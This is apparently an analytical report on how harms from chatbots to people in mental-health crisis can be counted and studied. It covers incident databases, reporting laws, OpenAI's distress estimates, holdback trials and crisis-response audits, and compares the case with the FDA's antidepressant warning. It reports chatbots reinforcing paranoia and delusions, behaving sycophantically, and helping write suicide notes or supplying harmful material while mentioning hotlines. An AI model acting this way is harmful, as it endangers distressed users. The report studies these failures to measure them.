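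The cluster is therefore weak evidence that either change to ChatGPT caused the harm, but it does not rule them out. The third of accounts that did not involve ChatGPT could provide a useful check. If their onsets cluster in the same months, OpenAI's actions are unlikely to be the cause. However, fewer than 30 of these accounts would be dated if they gave dates as often as the rest. Knowing the model version would help more, but the form for relatives recorded only the platform.

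### What 13 minors can show

Thirteen of the 185 accounts (7.0%) concerned someone under 18. The over-representation ratio is 0.70 (7.0/10) if minors make up 10% of chatbot users, and 1.4 if they make up 5%. With only 13 cases, the ratio is also uncertain. At an assumed share of 10%, its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2.

A ratio of 0.70 would not show that minors are safer than the average user, because harms to them may be less likely to be reported. If harms to minors were only a quarter as likely as average to reach the Human Line Project, minors' relative risk would be 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. The bound that Dai and colleagues derived assumes only an upper limit on how readily a group reports. Showing that minors are safe would require a lower limit, which nobody has measured.

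The accounts suggest that minors' share of reported cases depends heavily on who does the reporting. Twelve of the 13 minors reported their own cases, so minors made up 12.6% of first-hand accounts but 1.1% of second-hand ones. If minors are 10% of users, the ratio of their share of accounts to their share of users is 1.26 for first-hand accounts and 0.11 for second-hand ones. The danger to minors cannot differ elevenfold depending on who reports it. Parents may not know about the conversations, or may go to a doctor or a lawyer instead of a support group.

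### Counting incidents from news stories

Two public databases collect AI incidents mainly from press reports. Volunteers submit stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which ones qualify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses language models to classify groups of related articles from a news service. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

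| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

Of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six described individual cases, three described safety tests and three were general stories about many users. The OECD monitor had over six times as many entries that year as the database, but half as many distinct cases.

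Duplicates account for much of the difference. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a death, the lawsuit that follows and a later settlement can each become a new incident. The software also accepts stories about general patterns. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, gathers dozens of articles from the last days of December 2025, in Chinese, Serbian, Spanish and other languages. Many repeat a single Wall Street Journal story about psychiatrists' concerns. The entry also includes an unrelated guide to connecting apps to ChatGPT.

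The AI Incident Database avoids many of these errors but depends on what its volunteers happen to read. 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Its entries also vary widely in the number of harms they cover. One 2025 entry is based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues counted harms instead of entries and found between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, compared with two for 2024.

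The steep rise in both databases does not mean that chatbots became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate that US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's assessment of its own models to every other chatbot. When the researchers modelled the uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

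### A death that could have gone unrecorded

Before a case can enter one of these databases, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI model and make it public. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a death whose connection to ChatGPT almost went unnoticed. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents and her best friend had not realised how ill she was, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry.

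Until then, nobody could have reported that the case involved a chatbot. OpenAI presumably had the conversation on its servers but had no obvious way of learning that she had died. Her parents decided not to sue, so reporters had no court filing to find. The case became public because her mother, a journalist, wrote about it. The log is not proof that ChatGPT contributed to the death. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but her mother believes it also kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

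Medical records can reveal some cases that never reach the press. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter describes a Danish study that searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 38 cases in which chatbot use appeared to have caused harm, involving fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. Unlike the press databases, this study has a denominator, but it can include only psychiatric patients whose clinicians noted their chatbot use. Rottenberg, for example, hid the danger she was in from her therapist, who therefore could not have recorded it.

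### Who must report what

Few laws require anyone to report harm from AI, and most of those that do were not written with mental health in mind:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Applied from August 2025, enforced from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | August 2, 2026, but the main high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
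| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Similar events | From January 2027 |
| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices | In force |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering ChatGPT, because it applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. These providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. Enforcement began in August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A death can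 qualify as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. But the provider first has to learn of the death and accept that link, and the AI Office does not have to publish the reports. A companion app built on a smaller model is probably outside the rule.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act lists August 2, 2026 as the start of the duty to report, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and education, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty probably has little practical effect. Even afterwards, a chatbot would not normally count as high-risk just because people confide in it.

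In the United States, a single suicide would fall well below the thresholds in the California and New York laws. Another California law, SB 243, will require companion chatbot operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not to report individual deaths. The FDA's rules cover only medical devices, and by May 2026 the agency had not approved any AI chatbot to treat a mental health disorder.

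The FDA may change how it regulates generative AI in medicine. It published a discussion paper in August (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*) and had received hundreds of comments by November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports assessing AI devices by risk but asks the FDA not to treat software as a device unless it meets the legal definition. Under that approach, the FDA would not regulate a general-purpose chatbot as a device, however many people used it for therapy.

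### For and against a public reporting system

Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting of severe events as part of a government adverse-event system for AI. Users and others could report anything else voluntarily. Developers could use the reports to learn from each other's failures, and governments could avoid unnecessary rules if the reports showed that some feared harms are rare. To encourage honesty, the system could protect people who report, as a US aviation scheme does by shielding pilots from some penalties.

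A standard reporting form could also easily fill gaps like those in the Human Line Project's data. More than half of the project's accounts gave no date of onset, its form for relatives left out diagnoses, and its analysis omits the model version. A standard form would not remove the bias in who reports, but it would make it much easier to tell whether a rise in cases followed a particular update.

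Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that overly broad reporting rules may bring agencies so many trivial reports that they miss the important ones, and that regulators are already short of money and technical staff. This shortage is one reason to extend existing systems instead of building new ones. The Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules for medical AI could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

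A duty to report known incidents could also backfire by giving companies a reason not to look for them. A developer that searches its conversations for signs of crisis will find more cases than one that does not, so its models will appear more dangerous in public figures. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to run the same search and publish its number of users alongside the results.

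Perhaps the most serious objection to a reporting system is that it is poorly suited to this kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues give chatbots and self-harm as their example of a harm too private or diffuse for individual reports to capture, and recommend surveys and company data instead. That is a good reason to combine reports with other evidence, as drug regulators have always done.

The proposed system's duty on developers would probably have missed Rottenberg's death, because OpenAI had no clear way to know about it. The system's public form could have recorded the death once her friend found the conversations, whether or not her mother was a journalist.

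## What OpenAI's count of users in distress can and cannot show

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. Unlike spontaneous reports, these estimates have a denominator, because OpenAI has its own record of users and conversations. They roughly indicate how many people use ChatGPT while in distress, but not whether it makes them better or worse.

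### The three estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for three kinds of problem. The last column below converts them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that total earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

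| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total.

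To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and measured how often real conversations matched them. It called the results an initial analysis that could change materially as its definitions and methods improved. It did not publish the error rates of its detection system.

OpenAI's weekly estimate is also not comparable with surveys that ask adults about suicidal thoughts in the past year. The share of users who show suicidal signs over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed them every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week.

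The count covers only the problems OpenAI chose to measure. OpenAI picked psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms. None of the three figures covers eating disorders or drug use, where safeguards may be weaker. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, researchers needed very little prompting to get detailed information about doses of illegal drugs from eight popular chatbots.

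OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February but did not update the distress estimates. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* notes that the company was claiming over 1 billion by September. If the share of users showing suicidal signs had stayed the same, user growth alone would have raised their number by 300,000 since October 2025, to 1.5 million a week.

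In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is weak evidence about safety, because any harm may fall mainly on the small group of heavy users.

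### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI released an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, on October 3, 2025, and later published the three estimates to accompany it. More than 170 clinicians helped with the update by writing ideal answers, rating responses and advising on the approach. OpenAI also made crisis hotlines easier to reach and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

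| Problem | Fall in unsatisfactory responses in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Score on hard automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

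OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the scores do not describe ordinary use. ABC7 News overlooked this when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, a figure that seems to come from the 91% score. Choosing such cases also exaggerates the improvement. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the old model's failures were due to chance, and even an equally good model would score higher on the same cases.

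The fall in unsatisfactory responses in real use is more relevant, but OpenAI gave it only in relative terms. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI also used the same guides to train and grade the model, so an error in the guides would affect both. The clinicians provide a partly independent check, although they agreed with each other on only 71–77% of responses. None of these measures covers what happened to users after the conversation.

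### When most alarms are false

Crises of this kind are so rare that even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the users it flags. Suppose that 0.07% of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a hypothetical detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
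| Showing signs | 504,000 | 56,000 | 560,000 |
| Not showing signs | 799,000 | 798.6 million | 799.4 million |

Only 39% of the 1.3 million flags are correct. The detector has flagged 0.163% of users, so a developer that published the raw count would more than double the true figure. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

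Here the estimated true share is (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.07%. But this estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the estimated true share from the same flags would be 0.126%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It does not say whether it corrected its estimates for those false positives. If the published 0.07% is the share its system flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.93%, because a less specific system would flag more than 0.07% through false alarms alone.

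Reviewers can estimate the number of false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, about one in 14,300 unflagged users is a missed case, so reviewers would have to check about 143,000 of them to find ten. The missed cases may also differ from the ones the detector catches. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that current filters catch overt content, such as open talk of suicide, but are relatively insensitive to early warning signs, such as a belief that slowly strengthens over a conversation.

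False alarms also make real changes look smaller. If an update doubled the true cases, the flagged share would rise from 0.163% to 0.226%, an increase of only 39%.

### Deaths that would happen anyway

At the world average suicide rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. The true number may differ, since ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of the world's population. Most of them would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, because the 800 million are weekly users. A recent conversation on a dead person's phone is therefore not evidence of harm in itself, though its content might be.

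If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 5%, it would cause 3,600 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 5%, it would prevent as many. OpenAI could find suicidal signs in 0.15% of users in either case, because people who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help, which is another example of confounding by indication.

A change in the share over time is also ambiguous. If a new model responds more warmly, more people may tell it about suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the share even if they became safer. A colder model might drive the same people away, which would lower the share without helping anyone.

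### Holding an update back from some users

The best way to measure an update's effect is a random holdback, in which the developer leaves a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a while. As in a drug trial, this removes confounding by indication. With two groups of equal size, each needs about this many users:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users with the outcome on the old and new versions. The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

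| Outcome on the old version | Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, 0.15% a week | Doubles | 15,600 |
| Suicidal planning, 0.15% a week | Rises by 10% | 1.1 million |
| Suicidal planning, 0.15% a week | Rises by 1% | 105 million |
| Psychosis or mania, 0.07% a week | Doubles | 33,600 |
| Death by suicide, 9 per 100,000 a year | Doubles | 260,000, for a year |
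| Death by suicide, 9 per 100,000 a year | Rises by 10% | 18 million, for a year |

ChatGPT has enough users to detect the change in every row of the table. A companion app with 100,000 users would have enough to detect a doubling of suicidal planning but not a 10% rise. These figures assume a detector that makes no errors. With the hypothetical detector above, finding a doubling of psychosis or mania would take about 77,000 users per group instead of 33,600.

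A developer can detect harm to a subgroup with far fewer users if it knows who belongs to that subgroup. Suppose that minors are 5% of users and that an update doubles suicidal planning among them but does not affect adults. To detect this, a developer that can identify the minors needs 15,600 of them in each comparison group, which means about 313,000 users of all ages per group. If it cannot identify them, it sees only a 5% rise overall and needs 4.3 million users per group.

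Identifying minors imperfectly still helps. If software correctly identifies 80% of minors but also mistakes 2% of adults for minors, about a third of the people it labels as minors will be adults. If the rate of distress then doubled among actual minors, the rate in the labelled group would rise by about 68%, provided minors and adults started at the same rate.

The developer also has to count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who stop using the chatbot. A sycophantic update might persuade distressed users to stay, which would raise the share of active users in distress even if nobody's condition had changed. If an update drove distressed users away, counting only active users would hide any harm to those who left. Tracking them requires surveys or health records, because they no longer produce conversations.

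A holdback cannot measure the effect of ChatGPT itself, because both groups use it. That would require a trial that randomly assigned some people to use a chatbot less or not at all. A holdback also ends once everyone has the update, which leaves the developer without a comparison group for harms that take years to develop.

### Comparing versions and using health records

Without a holdback, a developer can use an interrupted time series to compare the weeks before and after an update. However, news coverage, the school year or an influx of new users could change the results at the same time. A revised definition could also change them, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. The developer could avoid the problem of revised definitions by running the same detector on conversations from both periods.

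Comparing two models in use at the same time can be even more misleading. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to safer models, so those models receive more conversations with people in crisis. A simple comparison would make them look more dangerous than the models the conversations came from.

Health records could show outcomes that conversations don't, such as hospital admissions and deaths. The Danish study that found 38 cases of apparent harm had to rely on clinicians noting their patients' chatbot use. Linking a developer's usage data to medical records would also include people whose clinicians never asked about it.

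Suppose a million people agree to such a link and the developer randomly gives half of them an update. At the world average rate, about 45 people in each group would die by suicide in a year. Researchers could detect a doubling to 90 but could not distinguish a 10% rise from chance. Psychiatric admissions are more common than suicides, so researchers could detect smaller effects on them.

### Consent and privacy

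All of these methods require examining conversations that many users regard as private. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they review. One of them felt that she was reading people's diaries for a living. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.3 million weekly flags in the example above, the work would require about 2,700 full-time staff. Software therefore has to do most of the reviewing, which means fewer strangers read the conversations but the software has to analyse everyone's.

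Looking for harm in people with bipolar disorder would require the developer to guess who has it. Some of those people have never told anyone, and some of the guesses would be wrong. One wrong guess barely changes a statistic if the developer only counts the guesses and then deletes them, but it could seriously affect someone's life if the developer stores it or alerts a relative.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults consent in advance by naming someone for the company to notify if they may need support. A developer could also ask users for permission to include them in statistical monitoring, but those who agreed would not be typical. For example, someone who believes that a company is spying on them is unlikely to let it look up their psychiatric records.

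A developer could instead send a health registry the list of people in each randomised group and receive only the total number of admissions for each group. The developer would not learn who had been admitted, but the registry would learn who used the chatbot. Whether they could do this without consent depends on the country's privacy law.

Age is also difficult to infer. OpenAI's software estimates it from the age of the account, when and how the account is used, conversation topics and the age the user gives. Youth AI Safety Institute spent many days testing accounts registered to adults and found that ChatGPT never switched them to its teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists among the unknowns how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or are logged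 out. If detection often fails, OpenAI's statistics on teenagers will omit many who lied about their age, and those teenagers may differ from the rest.

Developers can share some information with outsiders without handing over conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent anonymised patterns to Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. This protects users' privacy, but Transluce has to trust the companies' summaries.

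### Studies of heavy use

Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that looked at users' wellbeing directly. People who used chatbots heavily were lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent, and the most isolated participants accounted for these results. A subgroup harm would produce this pattern, but so could confounding by indication, if loneliness led people to use chatbots more.

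Dohnány and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot and a user can make each other more paranoid. They set up conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing a chatbot with one of six personalities. Over ten turns about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This supports the idea of a feedback loop but does not show how often one occurs. No humans took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

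### The 2026 audits of crisis responses

Several groups have audited how chatbots respond to simulated users in crisis. These audits avoid confounding by indication because the auditor can test every model with the same kinds of users, but they cannot show what would happen to a real person afterwards.

Transluce tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Axios reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. However, most were too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some responses urged the user to seek help but also supplied the harmful material. A developer that checked only whether a response mentioned a hotline would count these as successes.

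In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the most common failure was that models recognised the crisis but did not do enough about it. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed 6,901 specific things that good responses should do. The researchers checked three AI judges against clinicians, then used them to assess the final responses of 25 chatbots against those criteria.

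The median chatbot met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. The median was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content but 46.0% for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service.

The 35.3% figure is less serious than it sounds, because only 5.5% of those conversations offered no route to human help at any point. Response length also tended to affect the rankings, and Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a response. Ideal responses that clinicians had revised met 98.7% of the criteria, but this is not a fair measure of human performance, because an AI model had drafted them from those criteria.

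Tests with short conversations may make chatbots look safer than they are. The chatbots in *DistressBench* scored 74.2% when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several, usually three. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an audit of nine chatbots with 810 simulated conversations. None was longer than ten turns, while real conversations can go on for days. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model, and 18 contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so this result does not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

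The audit closest to a before-and-after study concerns minors. It was run by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which takes some funding from AI companies. The institute ran the same set of prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made, and some protections had become worse. The institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks, and the testers had no comparison group of teenage accounts still on the old version.

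The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent accounts received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on such topics. According to Geo News, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media said some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how often simulated crises trigger alerts, with separate figures for new and established accounts.

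## What the antidepressant warning did

When a regulator finds that a product harms a subgroup, the simplest response is to warn people. The FDA did this in 2004 by requiring a boxed warning on antidepressants, and researchers still disagree about whether the warning protected young people or led more of them to die by suicide.

The argument that the warning backfired depends on three claims. First, the warning frightened doctors and families, so fewer depressed young people got treatment. Second, doctors did not provide the closer monitoring the FDA wanted. Third, as a result, more young people attempted suicide and more died. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

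### The main studies

Gibbons and colleagues (2007) made the first influential case that the warnings may have increased suicides by reducing antidepressant prescriptions. They reported that SSRI prescriptions for young people fell by about 22% in the United States and the Netherlands after the warnings. Suicides among young Americans rose by 14% from 2003 to 2004, the largest annual increase since systematic records began in 1979. In the Netherlands, youth suicides rose by 49% from 2003 to 2005. They predicted 3,040 more suicides in a year if extending the warning to young adults cut prescriptions across the US population by 20%.

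Lu and colleagues (2014) used the records of US health plans from 2000 to 2010. Insurance records seldom show whether an overdose was deliberate, so the researchers counted poisonings by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind) as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Two years after the warning, antidepressant use among adolescents was down 31%, while these poisonings were up 21.7% among adolescents and 33.7% among people aged 18 to 29 (The Japan Times, 2014). The researchers found no change in deaths by suicide.

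The most alarming figures on deaths come from Lu and colleagues' *Increases in Suicide Deaths Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (2020), which used US death records from 1990 to 2017. They estimated that the suicide rate among young adults jumped by 2.07 per 100,000 after the warnings. By 2010, there may have been 5,958 more deaths among adolescents and young adults than expected from the earlier trend.

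*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) then reviewed the whole literature. It found 34 studies and kept the 11 that met its standards for limiting bias. In those studies, treatment fell by 20% to 50%, fewer than 5% of patients were monitored as the FDA had advised, and drug poisonings and suicides increased markedly. Soumerai and Lu had also led the 2014 and 2020 studies, so the review is not an independent check on them.

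### How an interrupted time series works

Both studies by Lu and colleagues are interrupted time series. The analyst fits a line to the years before an event, extends it into the years afterwards as a forecast, and compares the forecast with what happened. In its simplest form, the model is:

rate in year t = a + b × t + c × after + d × years since the event

Here a is the starting level and b is the yearly trend before the event. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so c is the sudden jump at the event and d is the change in the yearly trend.

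This design is much better than comparing one year before a warning with one year after it. If suicides were already rising by 3% a year, that comparison would make the warning appear to have caused a rise that had begun before it. The design also compares a population with itself, so fixed differences between populations cannot distort the result.

Its main weakness is the forecast, which nobody can check. Suppose a country's youth suicide rate falls by 0.2 a year, from 10.0 per 100,000 in the first year to 8.2 in the tenth. A regulator then issues a warning, and the rate stays at 8.2 for six years. The forecast continues the earlier decline and reaches 7.0 in the sixth year, so the analyst finds an excess of 0.2 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 4.2 over all six. With 40 million young people, that is 1,680 excess deaths, although the rate never rose. The warning caused none of them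 if the decline would have levelled off without it.

The estimate of 5,958 deaths depends on the same kind of assumption, that trends from before the warnings would have continued. The sudden jump among young adults is better evidence because it depends less on how far the analyst extends the earlier trend. But linking the jump to a warning requires a date for that warning, and the FDA issued its warnings in stages from June 2003, extending them to young adults only in 2007. If a warning caused a jump among young adults before 2007, it would have to be a warning about younger patients.

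The design also cannot separate the warning's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same years. Analysts often address this by adding a comparison group that the event did not affect. But Lu and colleagues note that the warnings also reduced treatment among older adults, who would be the obvious comparison group.

### Fewer young people got treatment

The evidence is strongest for the first link, at least for the first few years after the warning. Several of the studies that Soumerai and colleagues kept found significant falls in care. Libby and colleagues (2007) found that SSRI prescriptions for children with depression were 58% lower than expected from earlier trends, and that paediatricians and family doctors diagnosed over 30% fewer cases of depression than expected.

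Fornaro and colleagues describe two cases from Italy that show how a warning could have this effect. A 24-year-old woman refused escitalopram after reading about it online and in the package leaflet, and her husband shared her doubts. A 23-year-old man with panic attacks stopped taking paroxetine after a few days, partly because of the boxed warning. He became dependent on a tranquilliser instead and lost his place in a football team. Both patients attempted suicide, and both recovered after they agreed to take the drugs. Like the six fluoxetine cases from 1990, these cases show that an effect is possible but not how common it is.

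The size of the fall is disputed. Lu and colleagues reported a 31% fall in antidepressant treatment in their 2014 study, while *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides* (Spielmans and Parry, 2021) puts the fall in that study at less than one percentage point. These figures can both be right, because the first is relative and the second is absolute. If 2.3% of adolescents would otherwise have been taking an antidepressant and only 1.6% were, the fall is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30%. The relative figure also depends partly on the forecast, because prescribing had been rising steeply before the warnings.

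Spielmans and Parry also cite evidence that the fall in prescribing was temporary and mostly affected less serious cases. Kafali and colleagues found that prescribing for young people had returned to its earlier level by 2009, and that it never fell among children whose parents described severe impairment. Valluri and colleagues found no fall from 2004 to 2006 among adolescents diagnosed with major depressive disorder. The decline was among those with less specific diagnoses or with dysthymia, a long-lasting and usually milder depression.

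If so, the young people at greatest risk lost the least treatment, which would make a large rise in suicides less likely. However, a study of diagnosed patients misses anyone who no longer gets a diagnosis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that doctors avoided diagnosing major depression because they feared lawsuits if a patient harmed themselves on a drug with a boxed warning. The fall in diagnoses fits this explanation, but it could also be a correction of earlier overdiagnosis.

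The effect outside the United States was small. According to *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*, SSRI use in the Netherlands and the UK doubled between 2000 and 2010. Use changed temporarily during intense news coverage, and these changes were larger among children and young adults.

### Monitoring probably did not improve

The evidence for the second link is limited but consistent. Only one of the 11 studies measured monitoring, and it found no increase. The FDA had suggested weekly contact for the first month, contact every two weeks for the second, and another visit at 12 weeks, but fewer than 5% of patients had that much contact. The reviewers, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, urged caution about drawing conclusions from so little research.

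An Australian audit supports them indirectly. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) describes a 2007 audit at Orygen, a specialist youth clinic in Melbourne. Staff had monitored only 30% of young patients on antidepressants for suicidal behaviour linked to the treatment, two years after Australia's regulator told companies to add the risk to their leaflets. There is no earlier figure for comparison, but if specialists monitored so few patients, busy family doctors are unlikely to have done much better.

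Counting visits would miss some possible benefits. The label also included advice for families to watch the patient, and nobody measured whether they did. In a reply quoted by the Cato Institute, the FDA says the warning is also meant to help doctors recognise that a patient who gets worse soon after starting a drug may be reacting to it. A doctor who misses this may raise the dose, as happened to the 19-year-old in the 1990 case series. None of the outcomes in the 2024 review would show whether doctors now make this mistake less often.

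### The evidence on suicide attempts is weak

The claim that suicide attempts increased depends heavily on using drug poisonings to measure them, and Spielmans and colleagues object to that measure on several grounds. Lu and colleagues cited a paper to show that it was valid, but two of that paper's authors replied that drug poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts. They also pointed to five other studies that had found no increase in attempts or suicides linked to the slowdown in prescribing.

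Poisoning counts include accidents and recreational overdoses, and exclude suicide attempts by other methods. They also depend on which drugs people have at home. Whitely and colleagues found substantial overlap between the psychotropic drugs that young Australians most often used to poison themselves and those that pharmacies most often dispensed. A change in prescribing could therefore change the number of poisonings without changing the number of suicide attempts.

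Spielmans and colleagues also think it illogical that fewer antidepressant prescriptions would lead to more poisonings by psychotropic drugs. This argument is less persuasive, because an untreated teenager can take a parent's sleeping pills. Having fewer antidepressants at home would, if anything, probably reduce poisonings directly, which makes an increase harder to dismiss.

The size of the increase is a bigger problem. If fewer than one adolescent in 100 lost treatment, and that loss explains the whole 21.7% increase, their own risk must have risen by more than 21 times the average adolescent's risk. Depressed adolescents attempt suicide far more often than others, but a rise that large would be an enormous effect from losing drugs that help only about one in eight young patients more than a placebo would. The warning could explain the increase more easily if many other adolescents also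 lost a diagnosis, a doctor's attention or therapy. Soumerai and colleagues found reductions in care beyond medication, so this is possible, but nobody has shown that the adolescents who lost care were the ones who overdosed.

### Deaths rose, but the cause is unclear

The 14% rise in suicides in 2004 was probably not due to chance. With roughly 2,000 suicides a year among children and teenagers, chance would typically change the total by about 3% from one year to the next. But the timing does not fit Gibbons and colleagues' explanation. Whitely and colleagues point out that SSRI use did not fall significantly until 2005. The boxed warning came in October 2004, too late to explain a rise across the whole year.

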